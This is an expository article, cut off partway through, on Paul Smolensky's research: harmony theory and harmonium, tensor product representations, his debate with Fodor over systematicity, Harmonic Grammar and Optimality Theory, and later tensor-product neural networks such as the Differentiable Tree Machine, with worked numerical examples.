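# Paul Smolensky's influence: his terms, his students and tensor products in neural networks

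## Subsymbolic, harmony, harmonium and tensor product: the terms of 1986 to 1990

Paul Smolensky is a cognitive scientist best known for mathematical work that connects neural networks with symbolic theories of thought and language. He studied physics at Harvard and Indiana University. According to *Paul Smolensky*, a profile published by his employer, Microsoft, he was a founding member of the Parallel Distributed Processing (PDP) Research Group at the University of California, San Diego, with Geoffrey Hinton, David Rumelhart and James McClelland. He then joined the computer science department of the University of Colorado at Boulder, moved to Johns Hopkins University as a professor of cognitive science, and later also took a post at Microsoft Research.

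Linguists know Smolensky for Optimality Theory, the theory of grammar he developed with Alan Prince. Machine learning researchers know his harmonium as the restricted Boltzmann machine, and some people who study the internals of large language models have revived his method for representing sentences and trees as vectors. Much of the vocabulary behind this work dates from 1986 to 1990, when he was in Boulder.

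The dominant account of the mind in cognitive science at that time was symbolic theory, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had done much to establish. It treats thought as rules applied to structured combinations of discrete symbols, much as a computer program manipulates expressions. Its fast-growing challenger was connectionism, the older name for neural network modelling, which treats thought as activity in a network of simple units. Each unit holds a number, its activation, and influences its neighbours through connections whose varying strengths store the network's knowledge. Symbolic programs could handle sentences and proofs but tended to fail outside the cases their programmers had foreseen. Networks learned from examples and tolerated noise, but researchers had no general method for representing a sentence in one. Some people on each side expected the other to disappear. David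 Ackley, Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski, in *A learning algorithm for Boltzmann machines* (1985), thought instead that someone would eventually have to bridge the two kinds of description, which Smolensky tried to do with mathematics.

### Harmony and harmonium

*Information Processing in Dynamical Systems* (Smolensky, 1986), a chapter in the PDP group's two-volume book, starts from an example of Roger Schank's. A diner gets a headache in a restaurant and, without effort, asks the waitress for an aspirin. The diner has a routine for restaurants and a routine for headaches (go to the medicine cabinet), but has never needed both at once. A memory made of whole routines would have none that fit this situation. Smolensky proposed that memory holds much smaller fragments, which he called knowledge atoms, and that each situation activates the fragments that are consistent with it and with each other.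 A routine is then a group of atoms that tend to become active together.

The network that carries out this idea has two layers. The lower layer consists of features, each with the value +1 (present) or −1 (absent). A feature might stand for a line segment in a letter, a patient's symptom, or a rise in an electric current. The upper layer consists of the knowledge atoms, each active (1) or inactive (0). Every atom has a pattern k, which assigns +1, −1 or 0 (irrelevant) to each feature. It also has a strength σ, which reflects how often the pattern occurs in the world. Connections run only between the layers. The network's task, called completion, is to fill in the remaining features after someone fixes the known ones.

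Harmony is the number that measures how well the features and the active atoms agree. For a list of feature values r and a list of atom activations a, it is

H(r, a) = Σ σ a h(r, k), where h(r, k) = (r · k) / |k| − κ.

The sum runs over all the atoms, but inactive ones contribute nothing. The product r · k is the number of features that agree with the atom's pattern minus the number that disagree, and |k| is the number of features the pattern specifies. Activating an atom raises harmony only if the share of specified features that match exceeds (1 + κ)/2, so a higher threshold κ requires a closer match.

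Suppose an atom has the pattern (+, +, −), strength 1 and a threshold of 0.5. With this threshold, switching the atom on raises harmony only if more than 75 percent of the features match its pattern. If the features are (+, +, −), all three match, so h is 3/3 − 0.5 = 0.5 and switching the atom on raises harmony. If the features are (+, −, −), two match (67 percent) and one doesn't, so h is 1/3 − 0.5 = −1/6 and the atom should stay off.

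The units switch on or off at random, with odds that depend on harmony and on a parameter T that Smolensky called the computational temperature. If switching an atom on would change harmony by I, the atom switches on with probability 1/(1 + exp(−I/T)). At T = 1, the atom in the example switches on 62 percent of the time for the matching input and 46 percent of the time for the other. At T = 0.1, the figures are 99 and 16 percent. The rule becomes strictly on or off only as T approaches zero.

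The probability of a whole network state is likewise proportional to exp(H/T). Smolensky justified the exponential by considering a network made of two unconnected parts. The harmony of the whole is the sum of the harmonies of the parts, and because the parts do not affect each other, their probabilities should multiply. The only continuous functions that turn sums into products are exponentials. This is the Boltzmann law from physics, with harmony in place of negative energy, so Smolensky could use the tools of statistical physics.

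He also derived the rule from the principle that a guess should assume as little as possible beyond what is known. Suppose an observer knows only that the first of two features is + on 80 percent of occasions. Many probability distributions fit that fact, but the one that assumes least gives (+, +) and (+, −) a probability of 0.4 each, and (−, +) and (−, −) a probability of 0.1 each. Smolensky proved that, with suitable strengths and a high enough threshold, the completions with maximum harmony are exactly the most probable completions under the distribution that assumes least. Harmony is therefore also an estimate of what the world outside the network is probably like.

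He named the machine that finds these completions harmonium. The name plays on pandemonium, an earlier pattern recognition system in which many small processes "shout" their contributions at once. In harmonium, all the atoms update together, then all the free features, alternating as the temperature falls. If it falls slowly enough, the network reaches a state of maximum harmony. During learning, an atom's strength rises a little whenever its pattern appears in the environment and falls a little whenever the pattern appears while the network runs without input. The strengths settle when each pattern appears as often in the network running without input as it does in the environment.

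The chapter's main application was a modest model of an expert's intuitions about a circuit with a battery and two resistors in series. Smolensky built it with Mary Riley and Peter DeMarzo to answer questions such as how the current and voltages change when one resistance goes up. Fourteen features encoded the changes in seven quantities, and 65 atoms encoded the combinations that the laws of physics allow. On the problem he reported, the network answered correctly in 28 of 30 trials without applying any rules. But the modellers had written the atoms by hand from the circuit equations and given them all the same strength, so the trials didn't test whether a network could learn such knowledge.

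Later researchers called harmonium the restricted Boltzmann machine, a name that follows Smolensky's own description of it. The book that introduced harmonium also had a chapter on the Boltzmann machine, Hinton and Sejnowski's network, in which any unit may connect to any other. Smolensky noted in a footnote that the two machines have the same basic dynamics, and that harmonium is in one sense a Boltzmann machine whose connections run only between two layers. "Restricted" refers to the absence of connections inside a layer, which also allows a whole layer to update in one step. Smolensky chose this restriction, although it required extra upper units, partly because he feared that networks with arbitrary connections would be "completely inscrutable to the theorist".

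The design lacked a fast way to learn, because the free-running phase takes many updates before the network's states reach their long-run frequencies. Hinton's contrastive divergence, published in 2002, shortens this phase by starting the network from a real example and running it for only a step or so. It then adjusts the weights according to the difference between the example and the network's reconstruction of it. The resulting estimate is biased but takes little computation, and from 2006 researchers used the method to train deep networks one layer at a time. A modern restricted Boltzmann machine also learns every connection weight separately, whereas Smolensky's learning theorem covered only the strengths of patterns fixed in advance. Smolensky therefore usually gets credit for the architecture, and Hinton for the training that made it useful. Microsoft treats the two designs as the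 same, listing "Harmony Networks (a.k.a. Restricted Boltzmann Machines)" among Smolensky's creations.

### The subsymbolic level

Smolensky already used the word "subsymbolic" in the harmony chapter, for an approach to cognitive science in which the most powerful description of the mind lies below the level of symbol manipulation. He cited Douglas Hofstadter, who had been arguing that symbolic descriptions of concepts are only approximate and that researchers should study processes he called "subcognitive".

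In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) developed the term "subsymbolic" into a theoretical position. He distinguished three levels for describing a mind. The elements of the conceptual level are the concepts people consciously use, such as the words "go" and "went", and symbolic theorists look for laws at this level. The neural level consists of brain cells. Between them he placed a subconceptual level, whose elements, the subsymbols, are the activities of individual units in a connectionist network. In Rumelhart and McClelland's model of the English past tense, for example, "go" is a pattern of activity over many units, and one unit in that pattern stands for a feature like "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". No single unit means "go", and each unit takes part in the patterns for many words.

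Smolensky had a practical reason for not theorizing at the level of neurons. Nobody knew what architecture the brain uses for problem solving, language and most other tasks, so there was nothing to base a neural theory on.

Smolensky accepted that symbolic programs model some thinking well, such as that of a physics novice who works through a problem by interpreting taught rules one after another. He denied that an expert's intuition or a native speaker's fluency consists of the same kind of rules running unconsciously. He claimed that complete, formal and precise laws for that kind of processing exist only at the subconceptual level, and that a description in terms of concepts will be incomplete, informal or inexact.

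Smolensky's dispute with symbolic theorists is about whether the exact laws of cognition lie at the conceptual level. He agreed that a digital computer can simulate any connectionist network and that a network can be built to run any symbolic program, but he denied that these universality results settle the dispute. When a computer simulates a network, the symbols in its program stand for activations and connection strengths, not the concepts that symbolic theorists had in mind. When a network runs a symbolic program, the exact laws still lie at the conceptual level, and his hypothesis would be false.

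The resulting view, limitivism, holds that networks approach symbol systems in the limit but realize them only approximately, so symbolic theories describe something real without being exactly true. It sits between two simpler views. Eliminativists hold that a mature connectionism will remove symbols from the theory of mind, while implementationalists hold that networks are merely the hardware on which symbolic programs run, as transistors are for ordinary software. The analogy is again to physics, where quantum theory holds everywhere and classical mechanics is a good approximation for large objects. Physicists can use quantum theory to explain why the approximation works when it does and where it fails. The word "limit" is fairly literal. Statistical physics derives the sharp laws of bulk matter by letting the number of particles go to infinity, and the harmony chapter tied the validity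 of symbolic descriptions to a corresponding limit for networks.

In Smolensky's view, both rival approaches give up something valuable. Connectionists who reject symbols lose the best existing analyses of what language and reasoning require, and would probably not get beyond simple tasks. Using networks only as hardware might make AI systems faster and more tolerant of faults, but would leave them as brittle as before.

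In 1988, though, limitivism still depended largely on work yet to be done. Smolensky said that he was formulating a position and leaving its scientific merits to be argued elsewhere. He called it "far from clear" that connectionist models had enough computational power for high-level cognition, and he put a serious empirical assessment at least a decade away. The most pressing gap was technical, because one cannot claim that a network approximates a symbolic structure without saying what it means for a pattern of activity to encode one.

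### Tensor product representations

Smolensky's work on tensor products began as a reply to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who had argued that connectionist models cannot represent structure adequately. He offered an answer in a conference paper, *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems* (1987), and gave the full theory in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990).

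Suppose each word has a vector, and a network represents a sentence by adding the vectors of its words. Addition ignores order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same vector, as McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. The network needs some way to tie each word to its position, which cognitive scientists call the binding problem.

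Smolensky's solution splits a structure into fillers, the elements it contains, and roles, the positions they occupy. Every filler has a vector f and every role has a vector r. To bind a filler to its role, one takes their tensor product f ⊗ r, which for two vectors is simply the table of all products of a number from f with a number from r. To represent the whole structure, one adds the tables:

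s = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

This sum is the tensor product representation, or TPR. As a small example that leaves out the verb, take "cat chases dog". Let the fillers be cat = (1, 2) and dog = (3, 1), and let the roles be agent = (1, 0) and patient = (1, 1). Binding cat to agent gives a table with rows (1, 0) and (2, 0), and binding dog to patient gives one with rows (3, 3) and (1, 1). The reverse sentence swaps the fillers.

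| Sentence | Sum of the fillers alone | Tensor product representation |
|---|---|---|
| cat chases dog | (4, 3) | rows (4, 3) and (3, 1) |
| dog chases cat | (4, 3) | rows (4, 1) and (3, 2) |

Unbinding recovers a filler. Each role needs an unbinding vector whose dot product is 1 with its own role vector and 0 with every other role vector. For agent this is (1, −1), since (1, −1) · (1, 0) = 1 and (1, −1) · (1, 1) = 0. Multiplying the first table by this vector gives 4 − 3 = 1 from the top row and 3 − 1 = 2 from the bottom row, which makes (1, 2), the vector for the cat. The unbinding vector for patient is (0, 1), which gives (3, 1), the vector for the dog.

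Smolensky proved that unbinding is exact whenever the role vectors in use are linearly independent, meaning that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. This requires at least n role units for n roles. He also considered a simpler procedure that multiplies by the role vector itself, which works, up to a scale factor, if the role vectors are at right angles to one another. The role vectors in the example are not, so multiplying by agent = (1, 0) returns (4, 3), an even blend of cat and dog.

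When a network has more roles than role units, errors grow gradually as bindings are added, a property Smolensky called graceful saturation. For role vectors drawn at random in N dimensions, the expected interference between any two is proportional to 1/√N. By his formula, a network with 100 role units can hold about 13 bindings before the expected interference is as large as the signal. He considered this figure pessimistic because errors of opposite sign partly cancel. A conventional memory with 13 slots, by contrast, stores 13 items perfectly but cannot store a fourteenth. McCoy and colleagues note that in practice unbinding can remain highly accurate even when the role vectors are not linearly independent.

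The 1990 article appealed partly because it classified existing models. NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text, took in seven letters at a time, with a separate bank of units for each position and one unit per letter in each bank. This input encoding is a TPR in which every filler vector and every role vector has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The past-tense model is also a TPR, with some of its units removed. Smolensky showed that nearly all earlier connectionist encodings of structure fit somewhere in the scheme, which ranges from fully local to fully distributed.

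Tensor products can also encode trees. One way is to give every position its own role, labelled by the path of left and right turns that leads to it. Smolensky proved that the basic operations on such trees, such as extracting the left branch, are then linear, so the same matrix works for every tree. A single multiplication can also find where in a tree a given word occurs. This matters for the quarrel with implementationalism, since a network that transforms a whole tree in one parallel step is not stepping through a symbolic program. But exact unbinding with independent roles is also what an implementationalist would want, so the encoding alone does not favour either view. Smolensky's case for approximation rested on what happens when roles overlap and on how the network then processes the pattern, which he thought it should do by satisfying many soft constraints in parallel.

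Nesting can also be handled recursively. A role can itself be a structure with its own filler and role, which makes the binding f ⊗ (f′ ⊗ r′), a three-dimensional block of numbers rather than a flat table. Each further level multiplies the size again, so with 100 numbers per filler and 10 per role, an item takes 1,000 numbers one level down, 10,000 two levels down and 100,000 three levels down. Giving every position its own role does not prevent this growth, because the number of positions in a binary tree doubles with each level and independent role vectors need as many dimensions as there are positions. Smolensky conceded the "potentially prohibitive growth" in his conclusion and left the task of controlling it to later work.

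Others adopted the tensor product in compressed form. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, place TPRs in a family of methods called vector symbolic architectures, which all bind contents to positions with operations on vectors. In a well-known member of this family, the holographic reduced representations of the 1990s, Tony Plate replaced the tensor product with circular convolution, which adds up the entries of the product table along its wrapped-around diagonals. Two vectors of length n then yield another vector of length n, however deep the nesting goes. In the cat and dog example, the table with rows (4, 3) and (3, 1) shrinks to (4 + 1, 3 + 3) = (5, 6), and the table for the reverse sentence to (4 + 2, 1 + 3) = (6, 4). Two numbers are still enough to tell the sentences apart, but too few to determine both fillers, which took four numbers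 to write down. Unbinding therefore gives only a noisy version of the filler, and the system has to compare it with a stored list of known vectors to find the nearest match. A TPR with independent roles needs no such list, but it is larger.

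## The debate with Fodor, work on grammar and the 2005 Rumelhart Prize

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

Fodor, a philosopher, and Pylyshyn, a psychologist, published their full case against connectionism in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Their best-known argument concerns what they called the systematicity of thought. Anyone who can think that Jack loves Jill can also think that Jill loves Jack, and other mental abilities are linked in the same way. Symbolic theory explains this easily. If people think in an inner "language of thought" with symbols for Jack, Jill and loving, and a rule that puts a name on either side of a verb, they can form both thoughts from the same symbols and rule.

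Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that connectionists had two unsatisfactory options. A network without structured representations cannot explain systematicity, because nothing prevents it from representing one of two related thoughts and not the other. A network that has structured representations, and whose processing responds to their structure, merely implements a symbolic system, which is the implementationalist view. They were also unimpressed by the term "subsymbolic", since subsymbols still represent things and symbolic theorists had long analysed sounds and word meanings into features smaller than whole concepts.

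Smolensky replied that tensor products offer a third option. A tensor product representation (TPR) has fillers and roles, so a network that can bind Jack to the role of lover and Jill to the role of loved can also bind them the other way round. But he denied that such a network merely implements a symbolic system. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, defended him by spelling out what "implement" requires. When machine code implements a program written in Pascal, the Pascal program is a complete and exact account of the computation. In the networks Smolensky had in mind, no description in terms of representations is complete and exact, as he had argued in 1988. This would be so even if every unit worked perfectly.

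### Are the parts of a tensor product really there?

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990), Fodor and McLaughlin rejected the third option. Their main objection was that the constituents, or parts, of a TPR need not be present when the whole is. When someone writes "Jack loves Jill", the word "Jack" is on the page, and they required the same of the parts of any symbolic structure. In the example from the previous section, the vector for the cat was (1, 2), which appears nowhere in the table for "cat chases dog", with rows (4, 3) and (3, 1). (The dog's vector, (3, 1), does appear, but only because of the role vectors in the example.) They argued that a part that isn't there cannot cause anything, so no process in the network can be sensitive to it.

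They also objected that a vector has no unique set of parts. If the role vectors had been (1, 0) and (0, 1), the same table would encode a different sentence, with the dog still as patient but (4, 3) as the agent. They added that connectionism doesn't require tensor products, so it only permits the systematicity that a symbolic architecture guarantees. One could just as well, they wrote, wire a network so that it can represent aRb if and only if it can represent *The Last of the Mohicans*.

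Guarini had reasonable answers to these two further objections. A symbolic system also needs a mechanism that divides "Jack loves Jill" at the spaces rather than into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". In a tensor product network, the architecture likewise determines which roles and fillers to look for. To the objection that connectionism doesn't guarantee systematicity, he replied that "connectionism" was too loose a term to be a fair target. An architecture in which any filler can combine with any role guarantees systematicity. But this helps only if the mind has such an architecture, and the argument gives no reason to expect that a brain, or a network that learns from examples, would develop one.

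The causal objection is harder to assess, but the same example shows how a network can respond to parts that are not separately present. A network could take the table for "cat chases dog", keep the first number in each row and replace the second with the first minus the second. The row (4, 3) would become (4, 1) and (3, 1) would become (3, 2), which gives the table for "dog chases cat". This arithmetic swaps agent and patient for any two fillers without extracting either filler's vector. A conventional symbolic program would fetch both words and swap them.

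A defender of symbolic theory can reply that the result is exactly what a symbolic rule for exchanging agent and patient would give. In *Language of Thought*, Aydede (1997) took a position between the two sides. He noted that Fodor and McLaughlin had treated the need for explicit parts as obvious and had hardly argued for it, and he considered it an open empirical question. But he argued that the language-of-thought hypothesis requires only structured representations and processes that respond to the structure, however a physical system achieves this. A successful tensor product network would then be a new kind of language of thought, not an alternative to one. Smolensky's own wording sometimes suggested this reading. When he introduced his work on grammar, he described symbolic computation as a "higher-level virtual machine" realized in a network, and in computing, an implementation provides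 a virtual machine.

### Later replies

The exchange went on for most of the 1990s. McLaughlin (1997), in *Classical constituents in Smolensky's ICS architecture*, had room to answer only part of a 67-page reply from Smolensky. By then Smolensky held that the vectors encode symbolic trees, and that the structure of the trees explains the systematic behaviour "acausally", without being a cause. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the problem of systematicity (continued)*, thought this sounded like the offer of a free lunch and concluded that there was nothing to it.

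Smolensky had meanwhile built his ideas into what he called the Integrated Connectionist/Symbolic (ICS) architecture. In this theory of the mind, a network does the processing, and symbols describe the structures it represents and the functions it computes. He and the linguist Géraldine Legendre set it out in the two volumes of *The Harmonic Mind* (2006). *Symbolic functions from neural computation* (Smolensky, 2012), a synopsis of the book's formal core, proved that a single linear transformation can compute any function in a certain class of recursive operations on trees. Smolensky argued that the network computes a symbolic function, but that no algorithm over symbols describes the steps inside it.

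Smolensky said that neither side persuaded the other, according to *Classicism, Connectionistm, and The Harmonic Mind*, a blog report by the chair of a philosophy conference session on *The Harmonic Mind*. He was surprised that Fodor had picked him as "the enemy", since he kept the symbolic structures that most connectionists wanted to abolish. He said most connectionists ignored his proposal too, because he had never shown, with a working model and empirical data, that his approach did better than ordinary networks.

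McLaughlin continued to defend the original challenge in *Systematicity redux* (2009), arguing that thought is systematic and that connectionists must explain why if they want to replace the language of thought. Smolensky accepted that demand. He and his critics disagree about whether a symbolic theory has to be right about the steps of mental processing or only about what those steps compute. The table arithmetic above counts against symbolic theory if the theory has to be right about the steps, but otherwise it is an implementation of the theory.

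### Harmonic Grammar and Optimality Theory

From 1990 Smolensky worked mainly on grammar. With Legendre and Yoshiro Miyata he proposed Harmonic Grammar, which combines harmony with tensor products. In a network where any unit may connect to any other, one can calculate harmony by multiplying the activations of each pair of connected units by the strength of their connection and adding up the results. If the activations form a TPR, which is a sum of bindings, the total splits into one number for each binding and one for each pair of bindings. For example, the number for a plural subject with a singular verb might be negative. The connection strengths therefore act as soft rules that reward or penalize combinations of parts, and the grammatical structure is the one with the highest harmony. The three first applied this to French intransitive verbs, trying to unite explanations based on syntax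 and on meaning.

According to the Cognitive Science Society's *David E. Rumelhart Prize* page, Smolensky met Alan Prince in 1988 for what was supposed to be a confrontation. Prince, who studied the sound patterns of languages, was a leading phonologist and a critic of connectionist research on language. But the two found they shared a respect for formal analysis and began to work together. In a book manuscript they circulated in 1993, they presented Optimality Theory, which kept the conflicting constraints of Harmonic Grammar but replaced the numerical weights with a ranking.

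Suppose a grammar has to choose between two pronunciations of a word, A and B. A breaks constraint 1 once, and B breaks constraint 2 twice.

| Candidate | Violations of constraint 1 (weight 3) | Violations of constraint 2 (weight 2) | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −3 |
| B | 0 | 2 | −4 |

In Harmonic Grammar, A wins because −3 is higher than −4. In Optimality Theory, with constraint 1 ranked first, B wins because A violates the higher-ranked constraint, and no number of violations of lower-ranked constraints can outweigh that. If constraint 1 had a weight of 5, A would score −5 and B would win in Harmonic Grammar too. Weights can give the same result as a ranking as long as the higher constraints are heavy enough to outweigh all the violations below them.

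Prince and Smolensky preferred ranks because weights allow patterns that seemed unlike those of real languages. With the weights in the table, B wins if it breaks constraint 2 once (−2 against −3) but loses if it does so twice (−4 against −3), so the choice depends on counting violations.

In Optimality Theory every language has the same constraints, and grammars differ only in how they rank them. Take three constraints: no consonant clusters, no deleting sounds and no inserting sounds. For the input "flask", the candidate "flask" breaks only the first, "fas" only the second and "falasak" only the third. The winner is the candidate whose broken constraint ranks lowest. The three constraints can be ranked in six ways, which yield just these three outcomes. No ranking produces "falas", which inserts a vowel and deletes a consonant. Linguists can therefore use a list of constraints to work out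 which languages should be possible, and then check whether actual languages fit.

The Cognitive Science Society describes Optimality Theory as the first major challenger to the rule-based framework of Noam Chomsky and Morris Halle, on which phonologists had relied since the 1960s. *On the rapid expansion of optimality theory*, a historical study, attributes the theory's almost overnight success in American phonology largely to Prince and Smolensky's efforts to publicize it and to a feeling among some phonologists that the field had stagnated. The theory takes from neural networks the idea that a good structure may break some constraints to satisfy others. But a linguist can rank constraints without holding any view about networks, so the theory's success does little to settle the dispute with Fodor.

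### The 2005 Rumelhart Prize

In 2005 Smolensky received the David E. Rumelhart Prize, an annual award of $100,000 from the Cognitive Science Society. The prize's founders wanted to honour formal approaches to human cognition, according to *The Rumelhart Prize at 10* (Bechtel, Behrmann and colleagues, 2010), which Smolensky co-wrote. Rumelhart, with whom Smolensky had trained, had built both connectionist and symbolic models.

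The Cognitive Science Society, in its citation, likens connectionist and symbolic theory to quantum and classical physics, as Smolensky had done since the 1980s. It sides with him against Fodor, arguing that connectionism in the ICS architecture does not "merely implement" a symbolic theory, because the account of processing needs the subsymbolic level and because the network provides the basis for a new theory of grammar. The society also credits Smolensky with a "formal isomorphism", or exact match of structure, between some properties of networks and symbolic computation. But Guarini defines implementation as an isomorphism between levels, so the society's two claims are consistent only if the match covers what the network computes and not how it computes it.

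The Society judged the collaboration that led to Optimality Theory to be his most influential work, and most of the citation concerns language. He and Legendre extended the theory beyond phonology to case marking and how languages form questions. With Peter Jusczyk, he developed a new way to test infants' knowledge of sound patterns in language. The citation barely covers engineering and AI. It does not name harmonium or mention any practical use of neural networks, and it devotes little more than a sentence to tensor products. The award came a year before researchers began to use restricted Boltzmann machines to train deep networks.

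The citation names six of his students: Matthew Goldrick, John Hale, Lisa Davidson, Adamantios Gafos, Bruce Tesar and Colin Wilson. In the Society's view, Tesar's work with Smolensky on how a learner could acquire a ranking of constraints remained the cornerstone of research on that question. Even 20 constraints have more than two quintillion possible rankings. Their method compares a form the learner has heard with a competitor that the current ranking wrongly prefers. It then moves the constraints that count against the correct form below a constraint that counts against the competitor. For example, a learner who hears "falasak" for "flask" moves the ban on insertion below the bans on deletion and clusters. Tesar and Smolensky proved that N constraints require at most N(N − 1) informative comparisons, or 380 for 20 constraints. The proof assumes that the learner knows the full structure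 of each form, including inaudible parts such as syllable boundaries.

Davidson worked with Smolensky on extending the theory from what speakers know to how they produce speech. Goldrick and Robert Daland later used Harmonic Grammar networks to connect speech errors with phonological grammars. Wilson and Bruce Hayes developed a model of how speakers learn which sound sequences are possible words. Its constraints have weights instead of ranks.

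### The return of weighted constraints

Other linguists besides Wilson also went back to weights. Pater (2009), in *Weighted Constraints in Generative Linguistics*, observed that linguists had largely neglected Harmonic Grammar because of influential claims that it makes wrong predictions about which languages are possible. Pater, Bhatt and Potts (2007) had already disputed those claims in *Linguistic Optimization*. They showed that weights could also account for phenomena that others had used as arguments for ranking. For the remaining problems, they proposed restricting the constraints themselves, using assumptions that had precedents in Optimality Theory and elsewhere.

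Weights also make it easier to borrow learning methods from neural networks. Boersma and Pater's *Convergence Properties of a Gradual Learning Algorithm for Harmonic Grammar* (2008) adapted proofs about the perceptron, an early, very simple network. Suppose a learner whose grammar chooses A in the table above hears B instead. The learner raises the weight of each constraint that A breaks more often and lowers the weight of each constraint that B breaks more often, in proportion to the difference in violations. With a step of 0.5, the weights change from 3 and 2 to 3.5 and 1. A then scores −3.5 and B scores −2, so the grammar chooses B. Boersma and Pater proved that such a learner always arrives at a suitable grammar if the language does not vary and the learner has complete information about the structure of what it hears.

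Optimality Theory remains a standard point of reference in phonology, but phonologists now also use weighted versions of it. Pater, in *Serial Harmonic Grammar and Berber Syllabification*, presented one as a version of Optimality Theory that reverses two of its founders' decisions, using weights instead of ranks and building a pronunciation in steps instead of comparing all the complete candidates at once. Hayes and Kaplan (2023), in *Zero-weighted constraints in Noisy Harmonic Grammar*, studied another, which adds random noise so that the same speaker can sometimes choose a different form. *A Modular Architecture for Typologically Controlled Lexicon Generation* (2026) describes a vocabulary generator that offers strict ranking, ranking with noise, Harmonic Grammar and maximum entropy grammar, the type Hayes and Wilson used.

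A maximum entropy grammar gives each candidate a probability proportional to exp(−penalty), where the penalty is the weighted sum of its violations. In the table, A has a penalty of 3 and B has a penalty of 4. If they are the only candidates, speakers should say A about 73 percent of the time and B about 27 percent. If harmony is defined as the negative of the penalty, this is the Boltzmann law that Smolensky used for harmonium in 1986, with the temperature set to 1.

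## Neural networks built on tensor products, 2014 to 2025

From 2014, Smolensky and his collaborators built the working models that he said his approach had lacked. In these models, the designer decides in advance that the network will represent things as fillers bound to roles.

Researchers call such work neurosymbolic because it combines neural networks with symbolic processing. The two parts are often separate. *Neurosymbolic Programming in Scallop* (2025), a doctoral dissertation, presents a programming language suited to this arrangement, in which a network might recognize handwritten digits and a logic program then add them. Smolensky's group instead encodes the symbols in the network's vectors, so that one matrix multiplication is both a step of neural computation and an operation on a symbolic structure. In *Compositional Generalization Across Distributional Shifts with Sparse Tree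 Operations*, Soulos, Conklin and colleagues (2024) call their own approach "unified" and systems with a symbolic core "hybrid". They argue that hybrid systems inherit the old weaknesses of symbolic AI, which scales badly and handles irregular data poorly.

### Partly active symbols

Smolensky, Goldrick and Donald Mathis introduced Gradient Symbolic Computation in 2014 under the name Gradient Symbol Processing. In this theory of human language processing, a symbol can be partly active, and several symbols can share one position. With the vectors from the earlier example, a position that holds 0.7 of "cat" and 0.3 of "dog" contains 0.7 × (1, 2) + 0.3 × (3, 1) = (1.6, 1.7). A tensor product representation (TPR) can bind this blend to a role as easily as it binds a pure symbol.

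The network favours structures with high harmony while also pushing each position towards a single, fully active symbol. It can therefore evaluate several structures at once before settling on one. The three researchers applied the theory to speech, where sounds vary continuously in recordings even though speakers treat them as distinct categories.

In 2022 Smolensky, McCoy, Roland Fernandez, Goldrick and Jianfeng Gao named the wider programme neurocompositional computing. They proposed that human-level intelligence needs representations that are built from parts, with this structure driving the processing, and that also lie in a continuous space, where a system can generalize by similarity and learn by small adjustments. Earlier theorists had considered these two requirements incompatible.

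### The first deep learning versions

In 2018, Hamid Palangi, Smolensky, Xiaodong He and Li Deng published a question-answering network that assigns a symbol and a role to each word and binds the two. It did about as well as a leading system of the time on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Its learned roles corresponded roughly to grammatical categories, although the training text had no grammatical labels.

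The TP-Transformer of Imanol Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues (2019) modifies the Transformer, the network design behind today's large language models. In a Transformer, each position in a text has a query vector, which the network compares with the key vectors at other positions. The network then collects value vectors, mostly from the positions whose keys match best. The TP-Transformer also multiplies the result by a role vector, entry by entry, which is equivalent to keeping only the diagonal of the tensor product table. The role vector lets the model encode how the position relates to the information it retrieved. The model set a new record on a dataset of mathematics problems in 56 categories.

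In 2021, Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber found a closer connection in linear attention, a simplified form of the Transformer's retrieval step. In linear attention, the memory of a text is a sum of products of values and keys. This is the TPR formula with values as fillers and keys as roles, and multiplying the memory by a query retrieves a value. The capacity limit is also the same, because the stored values interfere once there are more keys than dimensions.

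Other groups, often including Smolensky, used TPRs for summarization, translation and turning questions into programs. But in *Differentiable Tree Operations Promote Compositional Generalization*, Soulos, Hu and colleagues (2023) pointed out that this work put structure only into the representations, while ordinary "black-box" layers still processed them.

### Soulos's Differentiable Tree Machine

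Paul Soulos trained in cognitive science at Johns Hopkins, where he worked with Smolensky, and did part of his research at Microsoft. His Differentiable Tree Machine builds structure into the processing as well. It turns one tree, such as the parse of a sentence, into another.

The designer first sets a maximum depth and gives every possible position in a tree its own role vector, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. A binary tree two levels deep has seven positions, so it needs seven roles. Take a tree for "dogs chase cats" with the label S at the root, "dogs" as its left child and VP (verb phrase) as its right child. VP has "chase" on its left and "cats" on its right. Writing 0 for left and 1 for right, the TPR is

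T = S ⊗ r(root) + dogs ⊗ r(0) + VP ⊗ r(1) + chase ⊗ r(10) + cats ⊗ r(11).

The machine has three operations, borrowed from the programming language Lisp: take the left branch, take the right branch, and join two trees under a new root. As Smolensky proved in 1990, such operations are linear. The matrix for taking the right branch acts only on the roles and is

R = Σ r(x) r(1x)ᵀ,

where x runs over every position above the bottom level. Each term reads whatever sits at position 1x and writes it at position x. In the example, VP moves from 1 to the root, "chase" from 10 to 0, and "cats" from 11 to 1. S and "dogs" disappear because no term reads their positions. Joining uses matrices that move everything one level down, and then adds a label at the root.

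These matrices are fixed before training. The machine learns which operations to apply to which trees, and in what order. A controller, which is a standard Transformer layer, takes compressed versions of all the trees in memory as input. At every step it weights the trees and the three operations, and the machine writes the weighted sum of the results to memory as a new tree. If the controller gives the right branch a weight of 0.6, the left branch 0.3 and joining 0.1, the new root contains 0.6 of VP, 0.3 of "dogs" and 0.1 of some new label.

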